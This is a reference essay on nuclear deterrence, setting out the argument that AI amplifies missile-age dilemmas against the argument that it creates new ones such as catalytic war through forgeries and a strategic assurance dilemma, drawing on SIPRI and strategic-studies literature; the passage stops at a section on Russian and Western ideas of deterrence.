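# Whether artificial intelligence worsens the old problems of nuclear deterrence or creates new ones

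## The deterrence problems of the missile age and where AI enters

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. A government considering a strike on a nuclear-armed rival has to weigh the damage that the rival's surviving weapons could do in return. If it expects enough of them to survive, it holds off. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. Much of what nuclear states have built since the 1950s, from concrete silos to missile submarines, serves to preserve this capability.

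Long-range missiles made deterrence harder. They cut warning from hours to minutes, they could hit bombers on the runway, and nobody could recall them after launch. Artificial intelligence is now entering the systems that detect attacks, track weapons and inform commanders, and analysts disagree about its effects. On the amplification view, AI makes the existing problems of deterrence more severe without changing their structure, while on the novelty view it creates new kinds of problems. Understanding either view requires a clear account of the old problems, so those come first.

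### Four dilemmas, and a defence that worsens them

*Artificial Intelligence, Missile Systems, and Missile Defense* (Fortunato 2026) credits Bernard Brodie, one of the first American civilians to write on nuclear strategy and the author of *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), with the view that missile warfare is defined by the loss of decision time, the time between a credible warning and the last moment at which leaders can act. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and detection, confirmation and the call to the head of state use up part of that time. Leaders who fear that their missiles will be destroyed on the ground then have two bad options. They can launch on warning, firing a retaliatory strike on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed, and risk starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, or they can wait for the explosions and risk having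 few missiles left to retaliate with.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, argued that missiles made it harder to act on a doubtful alarm. The Air Force could send bombers up on such an alarm because crews flew under a "fail-safe" rule and came home unless they received orders to go on. A missile in flight had no reliable equivalent. Leaders would therefore want much less ambiguous evidence before firing one and would take longer to decide, even though missiles also shortened the time available for a decision.

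Most of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* concerns the vulnerability of retaliatory forces. Many commentators of the day thought that a few bombs deterred automatically. One of them wrote that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to hold off an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that this assumed the ten bombs would arrive. To retaliate, a force has to clear six hurdles. It must

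- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents,
- survive the enemy's attack,
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it,
- reach enemy territory,
- get through the enemy's active defences,
- and destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

A deterrent that fails at any one of the six hurdles fails entirely, and a measure that helps at one hurdle often hurts at another. A submarine at sea is hard to find but also hard to reach with an order. Dispersing weapons widely protects them but raises the risk of accidents. The attacker can study all six hurdles and pick the weakest. Counterforce is an attack on an adversary's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The standard defenses against it, which Wohlstetter was already weighing, are to harden the launchers, move them, or hide them under water.

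Vulnerability on both sides produces a third dilemma, which the economist Thomas Schelling analysed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as the mutual fear of surprise attack. A government that does not want war may still strike because it believes its rival is about to. In a simplified model, a government puts the probability of an imminent attack at *p*. If it strikes first, it suffers damage *F* from the rival's surviving weapons. If it waits, it suffers damage *S* if the attack comes and none if it does not. Striking first therefore has the smaller expected loss whenever *F* < *p* × *S*, or *p* > *F*/*S*.

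When the rival's forces are safe from a first strike, *F* is almost as large as *S*, and a government could justify striking first only if it were nearly certain of being attacked. When a first strike would destroy most of those forces, *F*/*S* might drop to a quarter, and believing there is a one-in-four chance of attack is enough. Each government knows the other can make the same calculation, so if one is alarmed, the other has reason to be alarmed too. Wohlstetter listed fear of an American attack among the circumstances in which Soviet leaders might sensibly choose to strike.

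Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Schelling's formula for it was that "neither in striking first can destroy the other's ability to strike back". Sethi uses this condition in *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review* (2024) to judge the balance among India, Pakistan and China. A slightly odd implication is that each side has an interest in keeping the other's weapons safe from attack. Direct communication also helps, since a government can use it to lower its rival's estimate of the probability of being attacked.

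The fourth dilemma is ambiguity about what a launched missile carries. A dual-capable missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and the side under attack cannot tell which from the flight path. Kristensen and Korda (2026) describe two dangers in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A state under fire from such missiles has to guess whether the attack is nuclear. A state that bombs its enemy's dual-capable launchers in a conventional war may unintentionally destroy part of a nuclear arsenal, which the enemy could mistake for the start of a disarming strike. Keeping conventional and nuclear units on the same base creates a similar problem. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all field dual-capable missiles.

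In principle, states could easily solve this problem by keeping their conventional and nuclear forces apart and saying so. But one missile that does both jobs is cheaper than two, and uncertainty about which forces are nuclear can itself deter an attack. Sethi reads China's mixing of the two as a deliberate attempt to make the United States afraid of hitting nuclear forces by mistake, and Fortunato attributes a similar calculation to Pakistan.

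Critics have argued since at least the early 1980s that missile defence, which seems to offer an escape from these problems, can make them worse. The enemy's defences are the fifth hurdle to retaliation on Wohlstetter's list, and interceptors that could never stop a full salvo might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. To the other side, a missile defence therefore looks like part of a plan to strike first, and even an imperfect one raises doubts about its ability to retaliate. The usual responses are more warheads, decoys, and weapons that fly under or around the defence. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile-defence system. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such defences in a 1972 treaty, but the United States left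 it in 2002.

### Where AI sits between sensor and weapon

Fortunato describes missile forces and missile defences as a chain that runs from sensors through processing and command to engagement. The nuclear version of this chain falls under the broader term "nuclear command and control", which covers the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect attack and to order or withhold nuclear use.

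That chain has long included automation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that nuclear operations have relied for decades on rule-based software, in which engineers specify what the system should do in each situation. Such software is dependable in the situations the engineers foresaw and poor in others. Most of what people now call AI instead learns its behaviour from large amounts of data, and no engineer can read off the rules it has learned. Four uses of this kind of AI matter for deterrence, and they are easy to confuse.

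An image or signal classifier labels a picture or sensor reading, usually with a score. It might have to distinguish a missile plume from sunlight on cloud, or a mobile launcher from a fuel truck. Data fusion combines readings from several sensors, for instance by working out whether a radar track and an infrared flash belong to the same object. A language-model adviser takes in text, such as intelligence reports, and produces a summary, an assessment or a list of options. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after launch without further human instruction. These systems fail in different ways. A classifier can give a wrong label, data fusion can report an object that isn't there, a language model can argue fluently for a bad conclusion, and an autonomous weapon can carry out an unwanted attack. Evidence about one kind of failure is of little use in judging the others. A decision-support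 system is any software that sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for a human who decides. It can include classifiers, data fusion and language models, but not autonomous weapons.

Infrared satellites, radars, reconnaissance aircraft and listening posts collect data at the sensor end of the chain. AI picks possible targets out of the clutter and labels them, but it does not add to what the sensors collect. If a launcher is in a tunnel or a missile is still below the radar's horizon, no classifier can find it in that sensor's data.

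AI has the most to offer in processing, because there is a lot of data and little time. Software merges tracks, tries to separate warheads from decoys, and ranks threats by urgency. Fortunato stresses that this ranking also determines what operators never look at, since somebody or something has to discard the noise. A well-merged track gives position, speed and probable point of impact, but it cannot show whether the warhead is nuclear or whether the government that fired it intends to stop there.

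At the command link, officers and political leaders interpret the available information and decide what to do. It is unclear how far AI is used at this stage, mainly because of secrecy. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI mostly supports nuclear command and control by predicting when equipment will need maintenance, running training simulators and monitoring forces day to day, and that it has no role in launch authority, targeting or crisis advice. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey of official documents and of technical, media and industry reports, places AI somewhat closer to the decision. It lists Chinese uses of AI for situational awareness and decision-making in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers. Its Indian examples tend to concern missile manufacturing, and its American ones include OpenAI models at the national laboratories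 that maintain the warhead stockpile. The two accounts are compatible, since an industry report that a radar contains AI does not establish what information from it would reach a president in a crisis.

In 2024, China and the United States jointly affirmed that the decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds that states generally agree on that principle but have no consensus on what it requires in practice.

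The engagement link is the weapon itself. AI helps cruise missiles navigate and recognise targets, helps assign interceptors to incoming missiles, and steers uncrewed aircraft and submarines. Saalman's examples from China include precision guidance in the DF-26, a dual-capable missile with a range of several thousand kilometres. Fortunato finds no association between AI and autonomous launch authority for ballistic missiles. The conventional weapons at this link still affect nuclear stability because they can threaten nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues give the example of uncrewed vessels shadowing an enemy's missile submarines.

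Much of the AI that affects nuclear deterrence is therefore in systems, many of them conventional, that find, track and strike targets. Most of the software is not used to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, as computers do in films.

### Three rivalries and their arsenals

How a state uses AI will depend partly on how likely it thinks its weapons are to survive an attack. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that doubt their ability to retaliate to accept riskier kinds of automation. The size and posture of each arsenal therefore matter. All the figures below are outside estimates, most of them from Kristensen and Korda's count for January 2026.

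India has about 190 warheads, Pakistan about 170 and China about 620. The three share disputed borders, and India and Pakistan are so close that an attack by either would come with very little warning. India promises punishing retaliation and builds its forces to survive an attack. Pakistan, whose conventional forces are weaker, keeps open the option of using nuclear weapons first, including short-range ones on the battlefield. China officially pledges never to use them first. India and Pakistan have traditionally stored warheads apart from missiles, which gives leaders time, though India may now be sending about a dozen warheads to sea on one submarine. Sethi, who writes from an Indian perspective, thinks all three can already retaliate well enough to rule out a disarming strike, and that the danger lies in accident and misreading. India has no strategic dialogue with either Pakistan or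 China in which to clear up a misunderstanding. Pakistan's arsenal raises the most concern about survivability because its sea-based weapons are still in development.

On the Korean Peninsula, only the North has its own nuclear weapons, while South Korea relies on its alliance with the United States. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 90. South Korea's defence minister told lawmakers in August 2026 that the North probably had between 80 and 120, according to a Reuters report carried by the Carnegie Endowment, while President Trump had just put the number at 57. The highest of these figures is about twice the lowest, which shows how little outsiders know about this force. North Korea is also adding dual-capable short- and medium-range missiles, so payload ambiguity is as much a problem here as in South Asia.

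The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, some 1,770 of them deployed, while China has 620. The gap is narrowing, but the more than 1,000 Chinese warheads that the US Defense Department projects by 2030 would still be only about a quarter of the American stockpile. Even the present Chinese figure is uncertain. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) can match the Pentagon's count only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built silos. They believe that China keeps nearly all its warheads away from their launchers, with perhaps 34 on deployed forces. China's posture is changing faster than its warhead total. It has loaded missiles into three new silo fields and is building the satellites and radars that a launch-on-warning policy would need. China once planned to ride out an attack and retaliate later, but its forces may come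 to depend on decisions made within minutes, as American and Russian forces do.

### A test for "new"

Any technology is new in some respect, and arguments about AI and deterrence can easily stall on the word. The working test in this reference is its own, not one taken from the literature. It puts three questions to each alleged problem:

- Would the incentive behind it exist without AI?
- Does AI change only a quantity, such as minutes, probabilities or numbers of weapons?
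- Do the old remedies still work?

If the answer to every question is yes, the problem is an old one that AI worsens, while each no supports the view that AI has created a new one. A no on remedies counts most, because governments would then need protections they do not yet have.

The ballistic missile illustrates the test. The incentive was old, since fear of surprise attack existed in the bomber age. Missiles cut warning time from hours to minutes, which was on its face a change of quantity, but one large enough to break a remedy. The fail-safe rule depended on those hours and on bomber crews who could turn back, and it had no counterpart for a missile in flight. The test therefore includes separate questions about whether a quantity has changed and whether a remedy still works.

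The inequality for striking first helps separate the old problems from the new ones when AI is involved. Software that finds more of a rival's mobile launchers lowers *F*, the damage to expect after going first. This is still the old vulnerability problem, only more severe, at least as long as hiding and hardening still work. Software that raises a leader's estimate of *p* on grounds that nobody present can check is harder to classify, because although leaders have always acted on bad information, they could usually ask the person who brought it how he knew.

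## The case that AI amplifies old dilemmas

Long before AI, governments feared that their missiles could be destroyed, misread one another's intentions and had too little time to make decisions. Fortunato, a doctoral candidate at Brazil's Army Command and Staff College, builds on this history and has recently called AI a "structural accelerator of existing strategic pressures". In this view, missiles and rivalries create the pressures, and AI makes governments feel them sooner and more strongly.

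Fortunato's argument rests on a comparison of ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and missile defences by four criteria:

- how far they shorten decision time,
- how hard it is to read a weapon's payload and the attacker's intent,
- where AI enters the chain from sensor to weapon,
- and what follows for escalation in a crisis.

The main problem with ballistic missiles is how little time they leave to respond. AI helps detect, track and classify them, which can speed up a response, but it also means that a wrong classification reaches decision-makers sooner. The main problem with cruise missiles is ambiguity, because the defender cannot tell which kind of warhead a missile carries or whether it is a single limited strike or the first of many. AI improves their navigation and target recognition, which makes them more useful against an enemy's forces but leaves their warheads just as hard to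 identify. Missile defences have the most to gain from AI because they must sort objects and assign interceptors very quickly, but a better defence gives a rival more reason to build up its own forces. In all three cases, AI worsens a problem that strategists already knew about.

The article is a qualitative review of other people's work and contains no new data. Fortunato does not measure how many minutes AI saves or examine an incident in which it misled anyone. A sentence on continuity in deterrence cites a 2021 work by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that is missing from the reference list. Time, ambiguity and escalation are missile-age concerns, so a comparison based on these criteria will tend to find missile-age problems. The criterion most likely to reveal new problems is where AI enters the chain, and Fortunato concedes that cyber interference, misclassification and opaque algorithms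 create "new forms of vulnerability". The article therefore supports a moderate version of the view, in which AI mostly amplifies old dilemmas but also adds some weaknesses of its own.

A fuller case for amplification draws on other authors and has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI performs functions that people or older machines already performed.
2. Rivalry, geography and doctrine create the incentives to escalate.
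3. AI therefore changes how severe the dilemmas are, and leaves their kind unchanged.

### Machines already did these jobs

Much in the history of nuclear command supports the claim about functions. Horowitz and colleagues describe an American system from 1968 that, once activated, could send emergency orders to forces in the field even if an attack then destroyed the command centres. Moscow had an automated network for sending battle orders. After the Cold War, Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, but computers could reportedly restore the wartime targets in ten seconds.

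Even computer advice on nuclear strikes predates today's AI by decades. The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a program called VRYAN to track the balance of forces with the United States and show Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that supported the leadership's existing belief that Washington wanted the ability to win with a first strike. The program's assessments then reinforced that belief. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders, many of them trained as engineers, may have found its numbers more credible than other evidence. Biased inputs, a feedback loop and too much trust in a computer were thus all present by 1983.

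The worry about automation is also old. Topychkanov (2020), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a SIPRI volume of essays on South Asia, cites a 1988 speech at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in which India's minister warned that new sensors and computers put command systems "in danger of becoming increasingly automated". This was ten years before India and Pakistan carried out the tests that made them openly nuclear-armed rivals.

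Topychkanov's own chapter, "New horses for an old wagon?", describes what AI would do at each stage of escalation in a possible South Asian conflict. During a period of rivalry, it would help leaders watch the other side. In limited fighting, it would support covert operations and guide combat drones. As a conventional war grew, the two sides would rely more on early warning and strategic command, and by the time of nuclear use all of these systems would be in use. These are all familiar military tasks, and Topychkanov saw AI as supporting them without deciding the outcome.

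His reason for that last judgement was that, in 2020, China, India and Pakistan had barely begun to put AI into strategic weapons. The Chinese radars, early-warning platforms and bombers in Saalman's 2026 survey belong to a later stage. His list of jobs still supports the amplification view, but his estimate of AI's importance reflects conditions in 2020.

AI can also do an old job and fail at it in a new way. Horowitz and colleagues themselves warn that an adversary can fool systems that learn from data, or corrupt that data, and in 2019 they knew of no complete fix. Precedents such as VRYAN show that the job is old, but they cannot show that AI will fail in the ways governments have learned to guard against.

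### Where the incentives come from

On the amplification view, the danger of an AI-assisted warning system depends on the relationship between the states that use it. Britain and France could each destroy the other's cities with missiles that would arrive very quickly, but few people worry about this because neither government expects the other to attack. If both installed the same warning system, a false alarm about a French strike on London would most likely lead to a telephone call. If India and Pakistan used identical software, the same alarm during a border clash would be far more dangerous.

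Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, argues that the effect of a new technology on relations between the great powers depends on the geopolitical situation. He expects its adoption by the United States and its allies to reinforce stability. Chinese planners who worry about an American disarming strike would hardly find American advances reassuring, but their disagreement with him would be about politics, which supports his general point that the geopolitical situation matters.

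Saima Aman Sial, a Pakistani analyst who contributed to Topychkanov's volume, argues that India's proximity makes Pakistan's nuclear forces harder to hide and easier to strike. She also cites India's missile defences, its purchase of Russian S-400 air-defence systems, its 2019 test of an anti-satellite weapon and its growing range of cruise missiles. In her worst case, India attacks a Pakistani military satellite, and Pakistan, which already fears Indian surveillance and automatic target recognition, moves its nuclear forces towards readiness. AI makes this scenario more frightening, but most of it would remain without AI. She expects Pakistan to respond with stronger defences or more mobile launchers, which are also old measures. It is harder to say whether mobile launchers can still hide from AI-assisted searches.

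India and Pakistan face nuclear dangers that AI did not cause. Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan researcher writing in the same volume, points to disputed borders and violent non-state groups. Neither Cold War superpower suffered a terrorist attack at home that it blamed on the other. India and Pakistan have agreements to reduce the danger, including a promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and advance notice of missile tests. But Topychkanov notes that none of them provides for verification. After the 2008 attack on Mumbai, India froze the dialogue that might have produced more agreements.

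Choices about automation also vary with a state's situation. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that "technology is not destiny", and they expect insecure states to accept more risk from automation. They contrast an American general, who in 2016 wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber for nuclear missions, with a Russian general who had said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Vladimir Putin presented Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as an answer to American missile defences. The two generals' remarks are thin evidence, but they fit the expectation about insecure states.

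The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge offers the most systematic support. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), she uses three Cold War cases to examine whether new technology by itself drove escalation that would not otherwise have happened. She largely doubts it, and argues that technology is usually an intervening variable, meaning that some earlier cause works through it. In her account, leaders first decide, for political or strategic reasons, that they want to be able to escalate, and then look for the means.

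South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* recounts one of Talmadge's cases, MC 48, a strategy NATO adopted in 1954. It threatened massive nuclear retaliation when the alliance's technology for carrying out the threat was still rudimentary. As better technology made the plan more feasible, policymakers grew more cautious about escalation. If technology had been driving the policy, the threats should have grown as the technology improved. In a 2023 talk on work in progress, *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Talmadge added a preliminary finding that bears directly on AI. Where new technology had contributed to escalation, policymakers had usually created the link deliberately, and it had seldom resulted from mistakes or accidents.

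An article in South Asian Voices applies her argument to the Kargil conflict of 1999, in which Pakistan sent forces into Indian-held territory in Kashmir. It concludes that nuclear weapons did not instigate the operation, because the plan was old and its aims, such as drawing international attention to Kashmir, predated Pakistan's bomb. But Pakistan carried out the plan only about a year after its nuclear tests, which weakens the evidence, because the timing also fits the opposite explanation, that the bomb made leaders bold enough to try it.

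Talmadge calls technology a "sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient" condition for escalation, which also leaves room for it to be decisive. When a weapon is necessary for a war to escalate, keeping it out of the war would prevent the escalation, whatever the politics behind it.

A larger problem is that the claim about incentives doesn't establish the conclusion. Even if politics is always the root cause of escalation, two rivals could still stumble into nuclear war through a new kind of machine error that no existing safeguard could catch. Talmadge's cases are evidence about why states escalate, but they don't show whether AI gives states a new way to do so.

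### When more of the same becomes something else

Even if AI only changes quantities, a large enough change in degree may amount to a change in kind. In Schelling's problem of surprise attack, striking first has the smaller expected loss once *p*, the estimated chance of being attacked, exceeds the damage ratio *F*/*S*. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *F*/*S* starts at 0.9. If better tracking of the rival's missiles lowers the ratio to 0.5 and then to 0.3, waiting is still the better choice. Another improvement of the same sort lowers it to 0.19 and reverses the decision.

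Warning time may have a similar threshold. If leaders need eight minutes to hear and debate the evidence, cutting the warning from twenty minutes to ten would rush them, but cutting it to seven would leave them unable to finish. Horowitz and colleagues cite some Chinese scholars who have imagined a "battlefield singularity" at which combat moves faster than people can decide, which would leave commanders with formal authority they could not use.

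States already close to such a threshold have more to fear from a rival's small improvement. An article in South Asian Voices largely agrees with Talmadge but argues this point against her. India and Pakistan are neighbours of unequal strength with little trust between them, so a modest gain by one side can convince the other that it might lose its forces to a first strike. The article therefore treats technology as a more independent cause in South Asia than it was in the Cold War, although it still considers policy and strategy the main causes.

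A defender of the amplification view can reply that the same inequality applies before and after the threshold, and that the same remedy works. If the rival puts more of its missiles where they can survive, *F* rises and waiting becomes the better choice again. Survivable forces also reduce time pressure, because a government that can absorb an attack and still retaliate does not need to match the speed of a machine.

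This reply works well for countries that can afford submarines and hardened communications, but less well for Pakistan, whose sea-based force is unfinished. A remedy can also stop working, as the fail-safe rule for bombers did. The objection is therefore right in principle. The claim that AI changes only the severity of the old dilemmas is true as long as the old protections hold, and each protection has to be checked separately.

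### What would count against the view

Another worry is that "amplifies" can describe almost any outcome, but too loosely to explain it. Corrupted data can be called a faster form of an old deception, and a chatbot that recommends war can be called a bad adviser. Even the hydrogen bomb could be said to have amplified artillery.

AI could also reduce old dangers, which complicates the claim that it amplifies them. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, argues that some uses of emerging technology may strengthen defences or ease the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that better surveillance could reassure leaders that no surprise attack is coming, and that cheap robotics could help weaker states defend themselves without relying on nuclear weapons. If AI can calm a rivalry as well as inflame it,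 anyone who claims that it amplifies old dilemmas has to say in advance which effect to expect.

The amplification view can be expressed as multiplication. Let *D* be the existing pressure towards nuclear use between two states, and *a* the effect of AI. On a strict amplification view, the danger with AI is *a* × *D*, so AI makes things worse if *a* is above one and better if it is below. The novelty view adds a term, *N*, for dangers that would arise even in a calm relationship, making the total *a* × *D* + *N*. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the two views are easiest to tell apart where *D* is close to zero. Strict amplification implies almost no danger from AI there, so a serious AI-related scare would be strong evidence against it. Between India and Pakistan, where *D* is large, almost any such scare would fit both views.

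The failure of the old remedies would also count against the view. Suppose two rivals had well-protected forces, kept their warheads apart from their missiles and had a working hotline, and an AI system still brought them close to nuclear use. The missile-age account of the danger would then be incomplete. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) go further in their introduction to a set of articles called *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*. They believe emerging technologies already affect stability in such a way that the assumptions of rationality and deterrence no longer hold.

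Real crises are unlikely to settle the matter soon. As Talmadge said in her 2023 talk, researchers are trying to estimate how technology that does not yet exist will affect "the likelihood of something that almost never happens". War games and experiments are a more practical source of evidence, provided they vary how secure the players' arsenals are. The amplification view would gain support if AI advice pushed only the vulnerable players towards a first strike, and lose support if it pushed the secure ones just as hard.

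## The case that AI creates new dilemmas

Many of the dangers attributed to AI, however large, are not new. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, expects AI in the conventional forces of India and Pakistan to speed up weapons, shorten the time for decisions, change beliefs about who has the advantage and make attacks easier to deny. The first three are matters of degree. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in June 2026, traces the risk to arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. Arms racing and miscalculation are as old as nuclear weapons, and machine speed further shortens the decision time that missiles had already reduced. Easier denial is more than a matter of degree, because a government that cannot tell who attacked it doesn't know whom to deter.

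The case that AI creates new dilemmas depends on identifying a new route to war that existing protections do not block, not just a familiar cause of war on a new scale. Many writers claim both, so the two claims have to be assessed separately to see which the evidence supports.

### A third party with a forgery

In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry denied the report. The political scientist James Johnson opens *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (2021) with this incident, which he treats as a modern version of an old fear, that of a catalytic nuclear war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other.

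Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, recounts the Cold War version. American strategists in the 1950s worried that a small nuclear power, by which they meant China, might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and end up the least damaged of the three. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made the argument, and Donald Kobe tabulated suspicion, retaliation and casualties for each country. The worry faded in the 1960s because both superpowers could devastate any state that tried it. It returned after the Cold War, when the Soviet collapse and new arsenals in South Asia and North Korea raised fears that terrorists might start such a war. But the terrorists Hayes describes still need a bomb, radioactive material, a reactor to attack or at least a believable threat.

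Johnson's instigator needs only information that both governments will believe. He sketches three fictional scenarios in his Modern War Institute article:

- A non-state group attacks two rivals' computer systems and makes each believe that the other did it. Johnson calls this a "double-sided" attack.
- During a tense period, someone floods social media with forged satellite images of one state's mobile nuclear launchers on the move. The other state cannot check them in time and strikes first.
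- A state hires hackers to forge a video of a rival's commanders planning an attack on a third country, then leaks it into that country's AI-assisted intelligence system.

Much of this would be possible without AI. Intelligence services forged documents long before computers existed, and investigators struggle to trace cyberattacks whether or not the attackers use AI. AI changes the scale of the problem by making forgeries cheaper and more convincing. Johnson wrote before the public had access to convincing video generators, so this part of his argument is now stronger. In the third scenario, unlike the Cold War version, the victim's software reads the forgery first, and the forger can design it to get past that software before any person judges it.

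AI's larger effect is to weaken the two main defences governments had against a catalytic war, which were threatening to punish the instigator and keeping nuclear material out of the wrong hands. Threats do little to deter a group that nobody can identify, and no government can lock up the means of making a fake video. *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), the journal article behind Johnson's shorter piece, describes deception as an increasingly accessible alternative to acquiring a nuclear weapon. Johnson also writes that AI is creating new paths to escalation and worsening old ones, so he partly holds both views.

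The best objection comes from Schelling (1960), who discussed third-party mischief alongside false alarms in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* and wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." If so, governments should worry less about preventing every trick and more about making sure that a tricked leader can safely wait, which again depends on survivable forces. Schelling also suggested that telling the other side about an accident, and asking it to sit still "until the dust settles", might calm it. Johnson accepts that in his second scenario software might expose the forgery, or the accused state might clear things up through a back channel.

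Waiting, however, helps only if later evidence is better than earlier evidence. When a flock of seagulls looks like a missile on radar, the alarm soon ends because nothing else confirms it, but a forger can keep supplying confirmation. A denial from the accused government is also weak evidence, since a government about to attack would deny it too. But no forger can fake nuclear explosions on the victim's own territory, so a government can always wait for that evidence unless it expects to lose its arsenal in the first few minutes. Johnson's mechanism therefore gets around two of the three old protections, but the third, survivable forces, still works for states that have them.

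The 2016 incident is weak evidence for Johnson in another respect. Israel and Pakistan share no border and were not in a crisis with each other, and the false report led only to an angry message. Johnson's own scenarios depend heavily on tension between the two victims. In the first, he expects leaders to skip a careful investigation because a crisis has already made them assume the worst. A forged signal may be a new way to trigger a conflict, but it still seems to require existing tension.

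### Knowing more about forces and less about intentions

AI could also create a new dilemma without any deception. The Belfer Center's *Strategic Assurance Dilemma*, a Harvard seminar announcement, proposes that AI makes a state more certain of what its rival can do but less certain of the rival's reasons for acting. States get better at detecting and deterring threats, but worse at convincing others that their own actions are limited or defensive. As a hypothetical example, the announcement describes the India–Pakistan crisis of May 2025 happening again in ten years, with faster missiles and commanders who rely on AI recommendations.

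The causal chain has five steps, which are easier to judge with an example. Suppose militants kill dozens of people in Indian-held Kashmir, and India bombs two camps across the border and announces that its strikes are over.

1. *Military awareness improves.* Pakistan's software combines satellite images, drone video and intercepted radio traffic. Within an hour it reports that India has scattered its aircraft, moved air-defence batteries forward and sent fuel to a missile unit. Older methods might have caught one of these.
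2. *Suspicion deepens.* India would do all three if it feared retaliation, and it would also do all three if it planned a bigger strike. Pakistan's generals know more about Indian forces than they used to and have more to explain.
3. *Reassurance loses credibility.* India says over the hotline that the moves are precautions. It keeps an armoured division in barracks to prove it. But India knows that Pakistan is watching, so the generals suspect that the gesture is staged.
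4. *Restraint looks like preparation.* India holds its fire for two days. During that time the software reports crews reloading and trucks moving, as they would in any army on alert. The generals conclude that India is using the pause to get ready.
5. *Stability weakens.* Pakistan moves nuclear missiles out of their bases to protect them. India's software detects the movement, and India's generals start at step one.

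The connection between the first two steps is the weakest. More information should not by itself make a careful observer more suspicious. If India is equally likely to make a given move whether it is preparing an attack or only protecting itself, Pakistan cannot learn which is true from seeing one such move or twenty.

Suspicion can still grow if each move is weak evidence of an attack and the observer treats related moves as independent. Suppose Pakistan puts the chance of an imminent attack at 20 percent, and its software detects five moves, each 1.2 times as likely if India is preparing an attack. If the five are independent, the estimate should rise to about 38 percent. But if one order to go on alert produced all five, they amount to a single piece of evidence, and the estimate should rise only to about 23 percent. A government that would strike first at 30 percent, and that wrongly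 counted the five as independent, would strike when its own threshold had not been met. Human staffs make this error too, but AI gives them many more related detections to miscount. Software designed to look for preparations may also never report that an expected one is missing.

Doubt about a rival's intentions is central to the security dilemma, which political scientists described long before AI. The Belfer Center concept takes its name from a narrower problem. Pauly (2025), in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, argues that a state trying to coerce another must convince it both that defiance will be punished and that compliance will not. Steps that strengthen the threat tend to undermine the promise. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes this conditional promise from ordinary reassurance, in which one state tries to persuade another that it means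 no harm. India's message in the example contains some of each, but the Belfer Center's definition is mostly about ordinary reassurance, which brings it close to the security dilemma.

Greater military power alone might also explain the effect. According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, the credibility of a promise to hold back depends on the coercer's power and reputation for restraint. If AI makes India's forces more dangerous, Pakistan may trust India's promises less for the same reason it would if India bought more aircraft.

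AI could change the effect of transparency, the usual remedy for the security dilemma. Schelling, for instance, discussed a 1960 American proposal to use observers during a crisis to verify that neither side was preparing a surprise attack. If better observation now increases suspicion, transparency worsens the dilemma it is meant to ease. That mechanism would be new, and it would be important because much arms control relies on states seeing more of each other's forces.

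The seminar announcement outlines this effect without testing it, and transparency may still work as a remedy in a different form. Schelling wanted the host country to invite observers to inspect particular things at a moment when it had a reason to prove its good faith. An inspector standing next to an unfuelled missile can resolve a question about intentions that would stay open even if AI surveillance detected a thousand passing trucks. So far, the concept explains convincingly how AI could worsen the security dilemma, but its account of how AI could change the dilemma is only a hypothesis.

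### Rivals with different ideas of deterrence

Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and the West, unlike the generals in this example, disagree about what deterrence means, and that AI will make the disagreement more dangerous. Her title refers to Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist who thought that nuclear weapons made states cautious because any leader could make the "easy calculations" of the damage a nuclear war would do. Zatsepina doubts that these calculations will stay easy when software shapes them, especially if each side's software starts from different assumptions.

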